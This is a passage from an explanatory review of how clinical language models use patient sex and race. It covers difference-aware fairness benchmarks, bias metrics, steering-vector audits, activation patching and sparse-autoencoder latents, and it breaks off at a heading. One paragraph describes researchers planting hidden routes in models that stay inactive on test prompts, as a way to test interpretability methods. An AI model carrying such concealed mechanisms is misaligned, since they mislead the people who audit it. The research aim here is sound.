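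Other benchmarks have the same gap. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health from the earlier benchmark in the GPT-4o comparison, which they introduced in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*. Ahmed and Sadka describe the 4,659 items in MedQA-Demog as "label-invariant". EquityMedQA, from Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, uses open-ended questions and human raters, who could in principle give credit for a justified difference. But Xiao and colleagues note that human rating is expensive to repeat at scale, and someone tuning an edit may need to run the test hundreds of times.

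### Benchmarks that reward correct differentiation

Outside medicine, researchers have built tests with both kinds of item. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then wrote eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions that require a model to distinguish between two groups and 1,000 that require it to treat them the same. One benchmark covers US law, under which a synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for some posts but a shop usually may not.

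Every question has three options: the first group, the second group, or no difference. If the first group is the correct answer whenever the groups differ, the answers fall into six cells:

| | First group | Second group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups should differ | A (correct) | B | C |
| Groups should be the same | D | E | F (correct) |

```
DiffAware  = A / (A + B + C)
CtxtAware  = A / (A + D + E)
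EqualAware = F / (D + E + F)
```

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model correctly identifies. CtxtAware falls when the model draws distinctions where there should be none. Neither metric is enough alone; for example, a model that correctly identified one difference and answered "no difference" to every other question would have a perfect CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of 0.001. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added EqualAware, which measures accuracy on the questions where the groups should be the same.

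GPT-4o and the small open model Gemma-2 9b scored 0.95 or higher on two older fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on DiffAware or CtxtAware. Wang and colleagues found that anti-bias prompts telling the model not to rely on demographics lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case they tried. After this instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the model to differentiate raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

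Changes inside a model can do similar damage. Zhang and colleagues gave models the same question with a note that the groups should be treated either differently or equally, and recorded which neurons (single units in the MLP layers) responded most to each note. Switching off the "different" neurons lowered DiffAware by 17% on average, and switching off the "equal" neurons lowered EqualAware by 35%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect. This shows that an internal edit can damage either ability, and that researchers need both scores to find out which. It does not show that one set of neurons controls fairness in general, because they selected the neurons separately for each question and tested only questions about affirmative action.

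No medical version of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks seems to exist yet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they omit medical reasons for treating groups differently, and Zhang and colleagues used only the half of the benchmarks that concerns values rather than facts. *DeVisE* comes closest in design because the same notes can test both wanted and unwanted sensitivity. A change in blood pressure often should alter the model's answer, while a change in ethnicity usually should not. However, *DeVisE* lacks cases in which a change of sex should alter the answer.

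### Measuring a change in the answers

For yes-or-no questions, the most sensitive measure uses the logits of the two answers:

```
LD(x) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no", for case x
gap   = LD(female version) − LD(male version)
```

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference (LD) for exploratory work because it detects partial effects that do not change the answer. LD is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. The gap in LD between groups should be zero on an invariance item. On a dependence item, it should match the difference that prevalence justifies, such as the 1.1 for groups with 3% and 1% prevalence. Averaging the absolute values of the gaps prevents a gap of +2 on one item and −2 on another from canceling out.

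Swap inconsistency is cruder but easier to understand:

```
swap inconsistency = items whose two versions get different answers / all items
```

This works for invariance items. For dependence items, researchers need to measure accuracy, and they should count an item as correct only if the model gives the right answer for each version. If they scored the versions separately, a model that ignored sex and called every troponin of 25 abnormal would still be right half the time.

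Totals can hide a lot of movement, so two more rates follow individual items through the edit:

```
fix rate   = items wrong before and right after / all items wrong before
break rate = items right before and wrong after / all items right before
```

Shaier and colleagues kept this kind of record when they added demographic details to 100 exam questions. The label "Asian" changed eleven of one system's answers, although accuracy fell only from 40% to 36%. Six answers went from right to wrong, two from wrong to right, and three from one wrong answer to another. If the label had been an edit, its break rate would have been 6 out of 40 (15%) and its fix rate 2 out of 60 (about 3%).

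Interpretability research, the study of models' internal workings, often uses another measure, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). It comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023):

```
FLDD = (LD before − LD after) / LD before
```

An FLDD of 0% means the edit had no effect. At 100%, the model gives both answers equal probability, and above 100%, the answer that was less likely before the edit is now more likely. An FLDD of 50% can be a substantial effect even if no answer has changed.

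FLDD measures how strongly an edit pushes on one case. It can be very misleading about bias, as this invented example shows:

| | LD before | LD after | FLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female version | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Male version | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Group gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The edit made the model less inclined to answer "yes" for everyone, which produced two high FLDDs but left the gap between the sexes unchanged. Applying the same formula to the gap gives 0%, which is the figure that matters here. FLDD also becomes unstable when the model starts out nearly undecided. For example, a tiny shift from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as 200%.

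### Separating bias from noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite one clinical agent whose answer changed in 8.7% of repeated runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. If swapping a patient's demographics changed 15% of answers, that would be well above the repeat-run rate for intensive care decisions but below it for controlled drugs.

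*Instability Floors* (2026) works out how this noise combines with a real effect. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p for the female version of a case and q for the male version. Two independent runs, one of each version, disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the female version alone disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the male version with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of those last two figures is the noise floor, and a little algebra gives:

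```
disagreement between versions = noise floor + (p − q)²
```

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the noise floor is 49% and the disagreement between versions is 50%. A real difference of ten percentage points therefore raises inconsistency only one point above the floor. Swap inconsistency is almost useless by itself for decisions this uncertain, so *Instability Floors* recommends reporting it next to the floor and testing the direction of the difference separately.

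Researchers who edit open models can avoid most of this problem by reading the logits directly, which involves no random choice, or by always taking the model's most likely answer. In *Instability Floors*, always taking the most likely answer removed all disagreement in three of the four locally run models and left 2.7% in the fourth.

Small test sets are a harder problem because they can miss large differences. Young and Matthews found no difference between groups that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, their first study, which used six cases and four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. They describe this as failing to detect a difference, rather than proving there is none. The same caution applies when a test finds no harm from an edit.

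### Checking what else the edit changed

A broken model can look fair, because an edit that makes it answer "no" to everything reduces swap inconsistency to zero. To guard against a related problem, *Test, then Route* (2026), a study that copies activations between prompts, counts a changed answer only if the two answer options together still have at least 30% of the model's probability. Below that threshold, most of the probability is on other outputs, so comparing the two options means little. For longer outputs such as summaries, someone has to read a sample of the text from before and after the edit.

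General ability needs a separate test, such as a set of medical exam questions unrelated to demographics. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which covers models that write chest X-ray reports, warns that a model can appear fair when it is equally weak for every group. One older fairness method in its comparison scored 9.36 on a measure of report quality, while FairLLaVA's method scored 34.32. A table showing only the gaps between groups would not have revealed a loss of that size.

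The models' explanations are also worth checking, because Benkirane and colleagues found that models can reach the right answer through biased reasoning. An edit could correct the final answer but leave that reasoning in the text a doctor reads.

Risk estimates also need a calibration check within each group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, defines calibration as patients with the same predicted risk having the outcome equally often in every group. A stricter version also requires the prediction to match that frequency. For example, a disease might affect 3% of women and 1% of men. If an edit removes sex and the model gives everyone a risk of 2%, the gap between the groups' predicted risks is zero, but the model underestimates women's risk and overestimates men's.

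Paired cases that differ only in the patient's demographics can't show whether an edit has removed useful clinical information, because the swapped version of the patient never existed and has no outcome. Researchers need real records with known outcomes, such as those in MIMIC-IV, and enough of them in each demographic group.

### Auditing a model with a steering vector

Steering can also be part of the test itself. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, leave the patient's sex out of the prompt and vary it inside the model, so they don't have to choose between labels, pronouns and names to indicate it.

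They first extract a vector for gender. They run sentences with gendered language through the model and score each one by how much more probability the model assigns to a feminine continuation than to a masculine one. They then subtract the average activation for neutral sentences from each sentence's activation and average the results, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores. This yields one candidate direction per layer. They use a second set of sentences to pick the best layer and set the vector's length.

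During the test, they edit the activation h at that layer, for every token:

```
ρ  = (h − h₀) · u
h′ = h − ρu + λv

h₀ = average activation for neutral sentences
u  = the gender direction, with length one
v  = the same direction, scaled to the model's usual range
λ  = steering coefficient, from −1 (male) to 1 (female)
```

ρ measures how far the activation already lies towards the female or male end. Subtracting ρu moves the activation to a neutral point, so every case starts from the same place whatever clues the text contains. Adding λv then moves it towards one end. Cyberey and colleagues repeat this for eleven values of λ, in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope S is the model's sensitivity to gender. If the probability of the correct answer rises steadily from 70% at the male end to 72% at the female end, S is one percentage point, because λ spans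 two units.

The last step compares S with a requirement chosen in advance:

```
invariance requirement:  |S| ≤ ε
dependence requirement:  |S| ≥ ε
```

Here ε is the smallest sensitivity that the auditor considers meaningful. The dependence requirement is too weak for medicine. It ignores the sign of S, so a model that applied the higher troponin limit to women and the lower one to men would pass. It also sets no maximum for S, so a model that greatly exaggerated a real difference would pass. A clinical version would need a target range for S that specifies its sign.

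Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four simulated decisions, using models with seven or eight billion parameters:

- In the judicial task, the model saw only a sentence spoken by a defendant, in African American or mainstream white English, and decided whether to convict or, in a separate question, between life imprisonment and death.
- In credit scoring, it rated 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks.
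- In university admissions, it accepted or rejected applicants on their grades, activities and recommendation letters.
- In the medical task, it answered multiple-choice questions from DiversityMedQA.

Steering sometimes revealed sensitivity that swapping words had missed. In credit scoring, changing "male" to "female" lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of "bad credit" by 0.7 points, while the slope from steering was −5.1 points. Cyberey and colleagues then replaced the gender field with applicants' first names. With names used almost entirely by one sex, the gap was −4.3 points, which is close to the steering estimate and good evidence that steering had detected a real sensitivity to gender.

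The size of the estimate is less dependable. In the judicial task, one race vector gave the legal model Saul-7B a slope of 19.7 points for convictions, and a vector built from other texts gave a slope of 4.6 points in the same direction. Swapping words did worse on this task because the direction of the effect depended on which words were swapped. Changing the dialect raised Saul-7B's conviction rate for Black speakers by 2.9 points, while stating the speaker's race lowered it by 14.7 points.

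In the medical task, most models differed by less than 1% in accuracy between groups, whether the researchers swapped words or steered the models. Cyberey and colleagues present this as a sign that their method does not exaggerate bias. But they had discarded the questions where biological sex could affect the outcome, so the result is weak evidence of how much these models use sex in medicine generally. The race result is further limited because the race vector came from differences in dialect, and it is uncertain whether these capture what a model represents when an exam question calls a patient "African".

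They also checked whether steering gender disturbed other information. In credit scoring, the influence of the most important variables, such as credit history, shifted by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made the same check for admissions but not for the medical task, where sex and the clinical facts are much more likely to overlap. They left tests of the dependence requirement to future work.

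### A worked scorecard

The following numbers are invented. A researcher tests an edit on 100 invariance items and 100 dependence items. Swap inconsistency on the invariance items falls from 25% to 5%, and accuracy on the dependence items falls from 90% to 60%:

| | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance items (both versions get the same answer) | 75 | 95 | 22 of 25 | 2 of 75 |
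| Dependence items (each version gets its own correct answer) | 90 | 60 | 1 of 10 | 31 of 90 |

A benchmark like FairMedQA covers only the first row, and a paper based on it could truthfully report that the edit had reduced inconsistency by 80%. Combining the rows would not help much, because the overall score drops only from 82.5% to 77.5%. The break rate on dependence items is 34%, which means that about a third of the answers that correctly took the patient's sex into account no longer do.

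Whether a hospital should accept such an edit depends partly on the mix of questions it asks the model. If 95 of every 100 are invariance questions, the edit prevents about 19 inconsistencies and causes 1.5 new failures on dependence questions. The edit prevents more errors than it causes, but one of the new failures could be a missed ectopic pregnancy, while many of the inconsistencies may be harmless changes of wording or rank. So clinicians should weight the items by how much harm a wrong answer would do, and set the highest acceptable break rate before anyone sees the results. For the most dangerous items that limit may be zero, but even an edit that broke none of 90 items could have a true break rate of about 3%.

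## Finding sex and race by activation patching

Before researchers can edit how a model uses a patient's sex or race, they have to find where the model represents it. One direct way is activation patching, in which a researcher saves an activation while the model reads one prompt, pastes it into the model's run on a second prompt, and checks whether the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If pasting one layer's activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that layer probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

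Ahsan and colleagues used activation patching to look for representations of patients' gender and race in four open models. They write "gender" rather than "sex" because it is unclear whether "male" and "female" in a model's output refer to biology or to social identity.

### Copying "Male" into a vignette

They started with OLMo-7B, which made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, as well as nearly all of its sarcoidosis patients. The search had four steps:

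1. Run "The patient is Male" through the model and save the MLP activation of the token "Male" at every layer.
2. Run a prompt that requests a vignette of a patient with, say, multiple sclerosis, and record the probability that the model gives the gender as "Male".
3. Run the vignette prompt again, but overwrite the MLP activation of one token at one layer with the saved activation from the same layer.
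4. Record the new probability, then repeat for every other token and layer.

The prompt told the model to begin its answer with "Gender:", so that the next token would be "Male" or "Female". Each combination of token and layer then gets a rewrite score, a measure from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023):

```
rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

p  = probability of "Male" before patching
p* = probability of "Male" after patching
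```

The score is the share of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" that the patch achieves. If the probability rises from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.5, because the patch added 47 of the 94 percentage points available. A score of 0 means no change, and a negative score means "Male" became less likely.

Ahsan and colleagues averaged the scores over six conditions for which OLMo-7B made too many patients women, including asthma and rheumatoid arthritis. The signal was clearest at layer 18 of 32, on the last token of the condition's name, the first point at which the model has read all of it. That token is "sclerosis" in multiple sclerosis and "osis" in sarcoidosis, which the model splits into three tokens.

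They then patched that spot and generated 1,000 full vignettes per condition. According to the first preprint by Ahsan and colleagues, pasting the activation at its normal strength did not flip the gender in OLMo-7B. Multiplying it by two or more made every patient male. The published version adds three models:

| Model | Layer patched | Condition | Male before | Male after patching | Male after patching and scaling |
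|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Multiple sclerosis | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| | | Sarcoidosis | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Multiple sclerosis | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| | | Sarcoidosis | 7% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 39 | Multiple sclerosis | 10% | 96% | 96% |

Patching a single layer changed most patients' gender in every model, but the right layer has to be found separately for each model. The preprint placed gender in the "middle" MLP layers, but Llama's layer 5 of 32 is early, and the word "middle" is no longer in the published abstract. OLMo-2-32B did not overrepresent women among sarcoidosis patients, so there was no excess to reverse.

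Patching can also damage the text. To check for this, Ahsan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to compute the perplexity of 500 vignettes before and after patching. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It stayed below 4 on average, compared with 15.5 for vignettes they had garbled on purpose. This rules out broken prose but is only weak evidence that the medical details make sense, since a fluent vignette about a man with a past hysterectomy could still have low perplexity.

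In the paper's example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, becomes Mr. John Smith, aged 45. The history of hypertension and type 2 diabetes stays the same, and a birthplace replaces the line giving the patient's race. Random sampling could easily explain that replacement, but a single pair of vignettes can't show whether the patch tends to change other facts.

### Sex inside the name of a disease

The source sentence does not have to mention a man. In a second experiment, Ahsan and colleagues took the activation from the word "prostate" in a vignette prompt about prostate cancer and pasted it into the names of the other conditions, again at layer 18. When they scaled the activation, every patient became male.

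Patching also changed patients from male to female. Only 8% of the colon cancer patients OLMo-7B generated were female. Patching in an activation from a preeclampsia prompt (preeclampsia is a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) raised that share to 96% at normal strength and 100% at double strength.

The "prostate" activation also changed sentences unrelated to medicine. Without the patch, the model continued prompts such as "The nurse was fired because" with "she". The patch changed the gender in 25 of 26 such sentences when applied at five times its normal strength.

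This is good evidence that the model attaches a sex to some disease names without any statement about the patient. The demographic and clinical concepts may also be entangled, meaning that they overlap in the same activations. The activation for "prostate" presumably contains information about an organ and its diseases as well as about men, and the patch copies all of it. Ahsan and colleagues report the gender of the resulting patients, but not whether urinary symptoms or prostate disease started to appear in their histories.

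### Race is harder to place

Among the patients OLMo-7B generated, 69% of those with sarcoidosis were Black and 74% of those with hepatitis B were Asian. The US figures are about 38% and 21%. For each disease, Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the patients' race from the majority group to each of three others.

High rewrite scores appeared in two places, at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. The researchers also tried patching neighbouring layers together, up to five on each side of the chosen one. These are the results for hepatitis B, as the percentage of vignettes with a patient from the target group:

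| Target group | Before | Layer 4 | Layer 4, doubled | Layer 4 and neighbours | Layer 19 | Layer 19, times five | Layer 19 and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 72 | 88 | 73 | 18 | 49 | 36 |
| White | 10 | 13 | 48 | 61 | 17 | 54 | 33 |
| Hispanic | 1 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 1 | 12 | 97 |

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that patching several layers works better than patching one, and that race is therefore more dispersed than gender. Their detailed results for OLMo-7B only partly support this. Doubling the activation at layer 4 alone worked as well as patching all the neighbouring layers, with averages of 78% and 77% respectively over the three target groups. For sarcoidosis, the averages were 76% and 74%.

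The wider patch worked clearly better than scaling one layer by five around layer 19, raising the average from 38% to 55% for hepatitis B and from 56% to 80% for sarcoidosis. A narrower group of layers could do worse than a single layer. Adding one neighbour on each side of layer 4 cut the share of Hispanic hepatitis B patients from 98% to 20%. White was the hardest target, and no setting exceeded 61% for hepatitis B or 70% for sarcoidosis.

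The pattern is more consistent in the three added models. In Llama, scaling one layer produced the target race in 66% of hepatitis B vignettes, and patching the neighbouring layers too raised this to 96%. For sarcoidosis in Gemma, the figures were 24% and 91%. In OLMo-2-32B, they were 24% and 78% for hepatitis B, and 8% and 76% for sarcoidosis.

Part of the difficulty may be that notes convey race in several ways. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied sentences from MIMIC-III notes that state a patient's race or suggest it, for example by mentioning a country of origin. They looked for MLP neurons linked to race and listed the words that each one promotes. For Black patients, the neurons found from explicit statements of race promoted words like "African" and "black", while those found from indirect mentions promoted "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, the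 neurons found from indirect mentions promoted "Russia" and "Moscow".

An activation copied from "The patient is Black" may therefore contain only part of what a real note conveys. When Hu and colleagues reversed the sign of the neurons they found, some biased predictions changed, but much of the effect remained. They searched only the last four layers, so they would have missed anything in the early and middle layers where patching had worked.

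### Patching patients in clinical tasks

A vignette prompt names one disease, so that disease is the obvious token to patch. A hospital note may name a dozen, so Ahsan and colleagues changed the method for clinical tasks. They saved the residual stream, rather than the MLP activation, at the word "Male" or "Female" and pasted it into the last token of the whole prompt, after the note and the question. In OLMo-7B, they used layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, both at double strength, after trying settings on 100 notes. The vignette experiments had also located gender at layer 18, but in a different activation and at a different token, so the clinical experiments do not test that location.

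The first task was to predict depression risk from 1,000 hospital courses of women with anxiety. The researchers left out notes that mentioned depression or a condition specific to one sex. For the gender comparison, they also replaced words such as "Mrs." and "she" with "patient". They then ran every note with both patches and computed the group gap:

```
Δrisk = average of (u − v) over all notes

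u = 1 if the model predicts risk with the "Female" (or "Black") patch, else 0
v = 1 if the model predicts risk with the "Male" (or "White") patch, else 0
```

OLMo-7B predicted risk more often for women than for men, by 3.5 percentage points (± 2.2), and more often for Black than for white patients, by 8.25 points (± 5.8). These figures are averages over four wordings of the question, and both gaps varied considerably with the wording.

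Ahsan and colleagues also stated the demographic in the prompt, using one wording, and found gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. Patching gave nearly the same gap for gender but almost twice the gap for race. Patching may have exposed a racial bias that an explicit label does not trigger, or doubling the activation may have exaggerated the effect. The difference could also be due to chance, because the spreads are so wide.

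None of these gaps is an error rate, because the experiment has no correct answer for each patient.

The researchers needed to know whether the patch had really assigned the demographic. They checked this with two of the four wordings, which asked the model to state the patient's gender or ethnicity:

- The strict check counts a success only if the output names the intended group. The rates were 96% for female, 94% for male, 79% for Black and 76% for white.
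- The relaxed check counts a success if the output does not name the opposite group. The rate was 100% for all four.

The relaxed check is too easy to pass, because an output that never mentions race counts as a success even if the patch did nothing. Under the strict check, which is more informative, race did not appear as intended in more than a fifth of outputs. Even a strict success shows only that the model wrote the intended race, not that it used race to judge the patient's risk.

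The second task was differential diagnosis. Ahsan and colleagues used one teaching case to compare men with women and another to compare Black with white patients, and had the model produce 500 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 between men and women (p = 0.004) and by 0.08 between Black and white patients (p = 0.02). Given the small p-values, repeated sampling on these two cases would probably find a difference again, but the p-values don't show whether other cases would differ too. A rank difference of 0.08 would rarely change what a doctor reads.

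### From controlling gender to correcting it

About 24% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are men. In OLMo-7B's vignettes of the disease, 6% of patients were men before the scaled patch and 100% were after it. The patch lets researchers control the patient's gender, but it increases the error from 18 to 76 percentage points. The rewrite score doesn't reflect this error, because it keeps rising until the patient's gender is certain.

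To match the real share, a researcher could apply the patch to a random 19% of vignettes, since 6% + 19% × 94% is about 24%. But picking each patient's gender at random in the right proportion and writing it in the prompt would be simpler, and this also works on commercial models.

Applying the same patch to every real patient's note would be dangerous. Patching in "Male", for example, could make the model apply the male troponin limit to women. Ahsan and colleagues use patching mainly to study bias, and suggest only that it could help find ways to reduce that bias.

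### Whether the model normally uses these places

A successful patch shows that the pasted information is enough to change the answer, but the model may still rely on something else when nobody intervenes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found a similar limitation when it traced where a model seemed to store facts, then edited the weights at various layers. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

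Detecting information in an activation is even weaker evidence. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups with how those groups answer opinion surveys. Some parts of the model arranged the groups much as the surveys did. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how a patch can succeed through a route that the model never normally uses. It calls this an interpretability illusion. The problem arises when researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. A tiny network with three hidden units shows how:

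```
hidden units: h = (x, 0, x)
output:       0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x
```

The network's output is 2h₂ + h₃, but h₂ is 0 for every input, so the network copies its input x to its output through h₃. The remaining hidden unit, h₁, changes with the input but has no effect on the output. With input 1, h is (1, 0, 1). Patching from a run with input 5 along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂ and leaves h₃ unchanged, but its result could be mistaken for evidence that it found where the network stores its input.

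GPT-2 showed a similar effect in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Patching a direction that an optimisation method found in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference.

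In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They developed the optimisation method in question and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks arrange information. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases.

They also argue that the test for illusions wrongly rejects h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal. When they removed the part of h₃'s direction that the output ignores, the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. But they left the remaining direction at its shortened length, and if it is rescaled to length one, the patch moves the output to 5. The misleading diagonal also passes the test when rescaled, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the test is reliable.

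Ahsan and colleagues replaced whole activations rather than parts of them, so the original objection does not apply directly, but a related one does. Pasting "Male" over "sclerosis" creates a combination that no ordinary text would produce, and doubling the activation moves it further from normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can also activate units that are inactive on ordinary text. On this point, the results from Gemma and OLMo-2-32B, where patching worked without scaling, are more convincing than those from OLMo-7B and Llama, where scaling was needed.

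Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen optimised a patching direction for this task in the altered models. For the three kinds of route that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes depended mainly on the planted routes.

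In the unaltered models, Liu and Chen found no successful whole-activation patch that depended on neurons outside their normal range. Among successful patches along the average difference between two groups, at up to five times normal strength, at most 0.2% did. That is reassuring about scaling, but their check caught only the easily detected routes reliably. It caught 80% to 94% of successes through those routes and at most 2.6% of successes through routes that kept every neuron within its usual range. It also examined only MLP neurons at the last token, whereas the vignette patch acts on the disease name and its effect has to travel through attention to reach the answer.

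The route a patch takes through the model may not matter to someone who only wants to force a particular output. It matters more in a hospital, because Grant and colleagues also show that a patch can have no visible side effect in one context and change the answer in another. Since no one can check every context, they recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it pushes activations from their natural range.

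## Finding race features with sparse autoencoders and switching them off

Activation patching copies a whole activation, so it transfers a patient's race along with everything else the activation contains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a more selective edit. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components, called latents, many of which people can interpret. If one latent represented only race, a researcher could switch it off without changing the rest of the activation. Ahsan and Wallace tested this idea on hospital notes in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (2025), which they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They found a latent for Black patients that had a large effect when they turned it up, but turning it off changed little on real notes.

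### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

SAEs are expensive to train, so many researchers use published ones. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models. An SAE first encodes an activation x as a much longer list f, which has one number per latent, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x from that list:

```
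encode:   f = JumpReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
rebuild:  x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec
train:    minimise |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active latents)
```

Training sets the weights W, the constants b and the threshold below which JumpReLU sets a latent to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the rebuilt activation is a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's strength. The penalty for each active latent is λ. The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope have 16,384 latents, while an activation has 2,304 numbers in the 2B (two-billion-parameter) Gemma model and 3,584 in the 9B model.

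Nobody specifies in advance which concepts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should learn. Training keeps the directions that rebuild the activations well with few active latents, and these may not match human concepts. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for concept A and one for concept B. To rebuild (3, 4), an SAE could use a latent for A at strength 3 and a latent for B at strength 4. It could also use a single latent along (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. If A and B often occur together, the penalty on active latents favours the combined latent. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that SAEs learn frequent combinations in this way.

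A researcher ablates a latent by setting its value in f to zero before rebuilding the activation, which removes the latent's contribution. Tokens where the latent was already inactive do not change, so ablation is more selective than deleting a fixed direction from every token.

### Which latents predict race

Ahsan and Wallace used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took one MIMIC-III discharge summary for each adult patient whose recorded race was White or Black/African-American. For each summary, they used a sparse autoencoder to encode every token's activation at a middle layer (12 of 26 in the 2B model, 20 of 42 in the 9B) and kept each latent's highest value across the text. They then trained a logistic regression to predict race from these 16,384 values. A penalty on the size of the regression's weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving a short list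 of useful latents.

In both models, the latent with the largest weight was one for African-American ethnicity, which Ahsan and Wallace call the Black latent. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. AUROC here is the probability that the latent has a higher value for a randomly chosen Black patient's note than for a randomly chosen white patient's, so guessing gives 0.5.

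Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so these scores may be evidence that the latent picks up indirect clues. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of patients who are Black, which Ahsan and Wallace do not report. If half the patients were Black and every mention of race were in Black patients' notes, the mentions alone could give an AUROC of only about 0.54. If instead one patient in ten were Black, the mentions could give about 0.72.

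The other latents near the top of the list have no obvious connection to race. In the 2B model, one responds to terms for dementia and other conditions of old age. In the 9B model, one responds to family relationships and another to descriptions of a patient as "interactive". Adam and colleagues found that MIMIC notes for Black and white patients cover different topics, which would explain why such latents help.

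### Rewriting the labels for clinical text

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, gives each one a short description based on general text. These descriptions often made no sense for hospital notes. A latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another, labelled as highway development, was active on words like "bypass", which in a discharge summary usually means surgery on a blood vessel.

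The original labels had some basis. The "vehicle" latent seems to respond to replacing parts in general, and cars are the usual example on the web. But a researcher searching the catalogue for medical concepts would have missed it, and one searching for race could miss relevant latents in the same way.

Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another model, Llama-3.1-70B, write new descriptions of the latents from discharge summaries. For each latent, they gave the model the ten passages that activated it most strongly and ten that did not activate it. They then scored each description by how well it predicted which other passages would activate the latent. The new description of the "highway" latent was about vascular access, dialysis and blood flow.

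### What activates the Black latent

The Black latent was most active on "Black" and "African American". It was also active on conditions that are more common in Black patients, including preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy (gestational hypertension) in the 2B model, and uterine fibroids in the 9B model. Other passages that activated it mentioned cocaine, gunshot wounds, incarceration or a fight with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI, where one of the passages that activated it most strongly was about a patient's son in prison.

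The toy example shows that an SAE can merge two concepts that the language model represents separately, so the mixture in the Black latent is not enough to conclude that the model treats cocaine as a sign that a patient is Black. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) also cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same activations, but from different random starting points, learned substantially different latents. Another SAE might have split the Black latent into one for ethnicity and one for crime. The mixture still reflects a real association in the activations, because training does little to encourage an SAE to merge concepts that rarely occur together or point in unrelated directions. Testing whether the model uses that association requires an intervention.

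### Strengthening the latent

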